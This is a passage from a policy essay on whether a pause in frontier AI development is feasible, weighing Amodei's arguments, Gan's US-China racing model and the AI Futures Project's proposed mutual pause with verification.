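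The case against such remedies is stronger for AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a six-month delay would result in 500,000 preventable deaths. Researchers would have to learn something extremely valuable to justify that. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, also argues that a moratorium by one country would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

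This argument also works in favour of a pause. The world has about eight billion people, so losing 500,000 lives is equivalent to a one-in-16,000 chance of killing everyone. A pause that led to that many deaths but reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in 16,000 would save lives on average. Opponents of a pause therefore need to show that it would barely reduce the risk, or would increase it by helping a less careful developer.

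The halts that took place generally fit the explanation, since most, like the recombinant DNA moratorium, required little sacrifice. But some technologies stay in use even though their users would rather do without them, as Bursztyn and colleagues found with students and TikTok. The students would have benefited from a shared break even if they had learned nothing from it, so the obstacle was the difficulty of leaving together.

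### Unplugging and pausing compared

| Explanation | Fit with unplugging | Fit with AI pauses | A case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known people pay, everyone learns | Strong | Moderate | Biologists halted their own work |
| Rivals gain | Weak for households, stronger for companies | Strong for long pauses | OpenAI stopped alone |
| Dependence | Strong | Weak if existing models keep running | Montreal Protocol |
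| No institution with authority and wish | Mostly the wish is missing | Both are missing worldwide | The 1974 letter worked without authority |
| Belief in inevitability | Moderate | Moderate | Abandoned weapons programmes |
| Vagueness | Moderate | Weak | The draft treaty is precise, but no government has adopted it |
| Poor bargain | Strong for useful technologies | Depends on the risk | TikTok |

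Funding would remove only some of these obstacles. A foundation could fund Winner's experiments and publish the results, which would solve most of the cost problem and clear up much of the vagueness. Funding would help less with an AI pause, because a government that fears its rival cares more about what the rival is doing than about who pays. Better inspections would help with a pause, but they would not persuade a town to give up its cars for a month.

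Several explanations for why pauses are rare depend on beliefs about danger. If leaders came to think that racing alone carried a 40 percent risk instead of 20, Gan's game would change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, a pause would seem more worthwhile, and governments would have more reason to use their authority. Such a change would have little effect on epistemological Luddism, since few people regard technologies such as the telephone as deadly.

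### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

The current argument about whether a pause is feasible is largely about China. Two of Amodei's objections to a pause are that AI will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely. These are reasons to think a pause undesirable rather than infeasible. His objection that authoritarian states would build AI first applies if only democracies stop, since in a mutual pause with good inspections those states would have stopped too.

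Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who want a pause want a mutual one. According to a commentary from Fudan University, an Anthropic report similarly says that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less than leading laboratories in several countries pausing together, with effective verification. Amodei's plan includes seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips.

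In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would involve, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. These questions matter because a pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning the race is smaller.

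Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether alignment needs just one or two more years or many more, and therefore about whether the United States can slow down enough without China. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, though Amodei does not say so explicitly.

In Gan's model, China would catch up in 12 months if the United States stopped completely, which is barely enough for the shorter of Amodei's two figures. A leader that only slowed down could stay ahead for longer. It could stretch the fastest period of AI progress from 18 months at full speed to almost 47 months, and the follower would catch up only at the end. That allows an extra two years but not the many years Lifland wants. If the model is roughly right, each side's view of China follows from its estimate of how long alignment will take.

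How the leader slows down also matters. Gan finds that delaying the use of new models in AI research, much as Amodei proposes, would lower the risk from the leader's own AI but raise the risk for the world if the follower kept racing. Most of the delay comes late in the period, when AI systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Gan also assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Amodei's waiting period might therefore need China's cooperation to make the world safer, even if it reduced the danger at home.

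A mutual pause could achieve very little if the agreement does not cover what happens afterwards. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause cuts the world's risk from 80 percent to 29 percent if only the leader pauses, and to 27 percent if the pause is mutual. Agreement matters more for longer pauses, because a leader that paused alone for more than a year would be overtaken. After a two-year mutual pause, the risk is 7 percent if the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI, but 79 percent if both countries have to finish safely.

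*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), describes a deal that does cover the aftermath. The United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, with a five-year pause near the end. The group recommends this deal rather than predicting it, and calls it the least bad plan it knows. The pause would be almost twice as long as the longest-lasting agreement in Gan's examples, so the two countries would need much cheaper inspections or much faster responses to cheating.

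The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Amodei's alternative is safe enough. His *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race in order to improve it. This argument gives outsiders a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong. Amodei's essays also set slightly different standards. In September he wrote that extra time could *greatly reduce* the risk, and in November that the right choices could make it *very small*. A fall from 25 to 5 percent would be a great reduction, but a 5 percent risk is hardly very small.

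Amodei's plan is easier to start, since companies can adopt parts of it without waiting for Beijing. The AI Futures Project's plan would provide more time but needs China's cooperation, which China has so far refused. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September appeal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this stance reflects the current rivalry and could change if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic danger in their own models.
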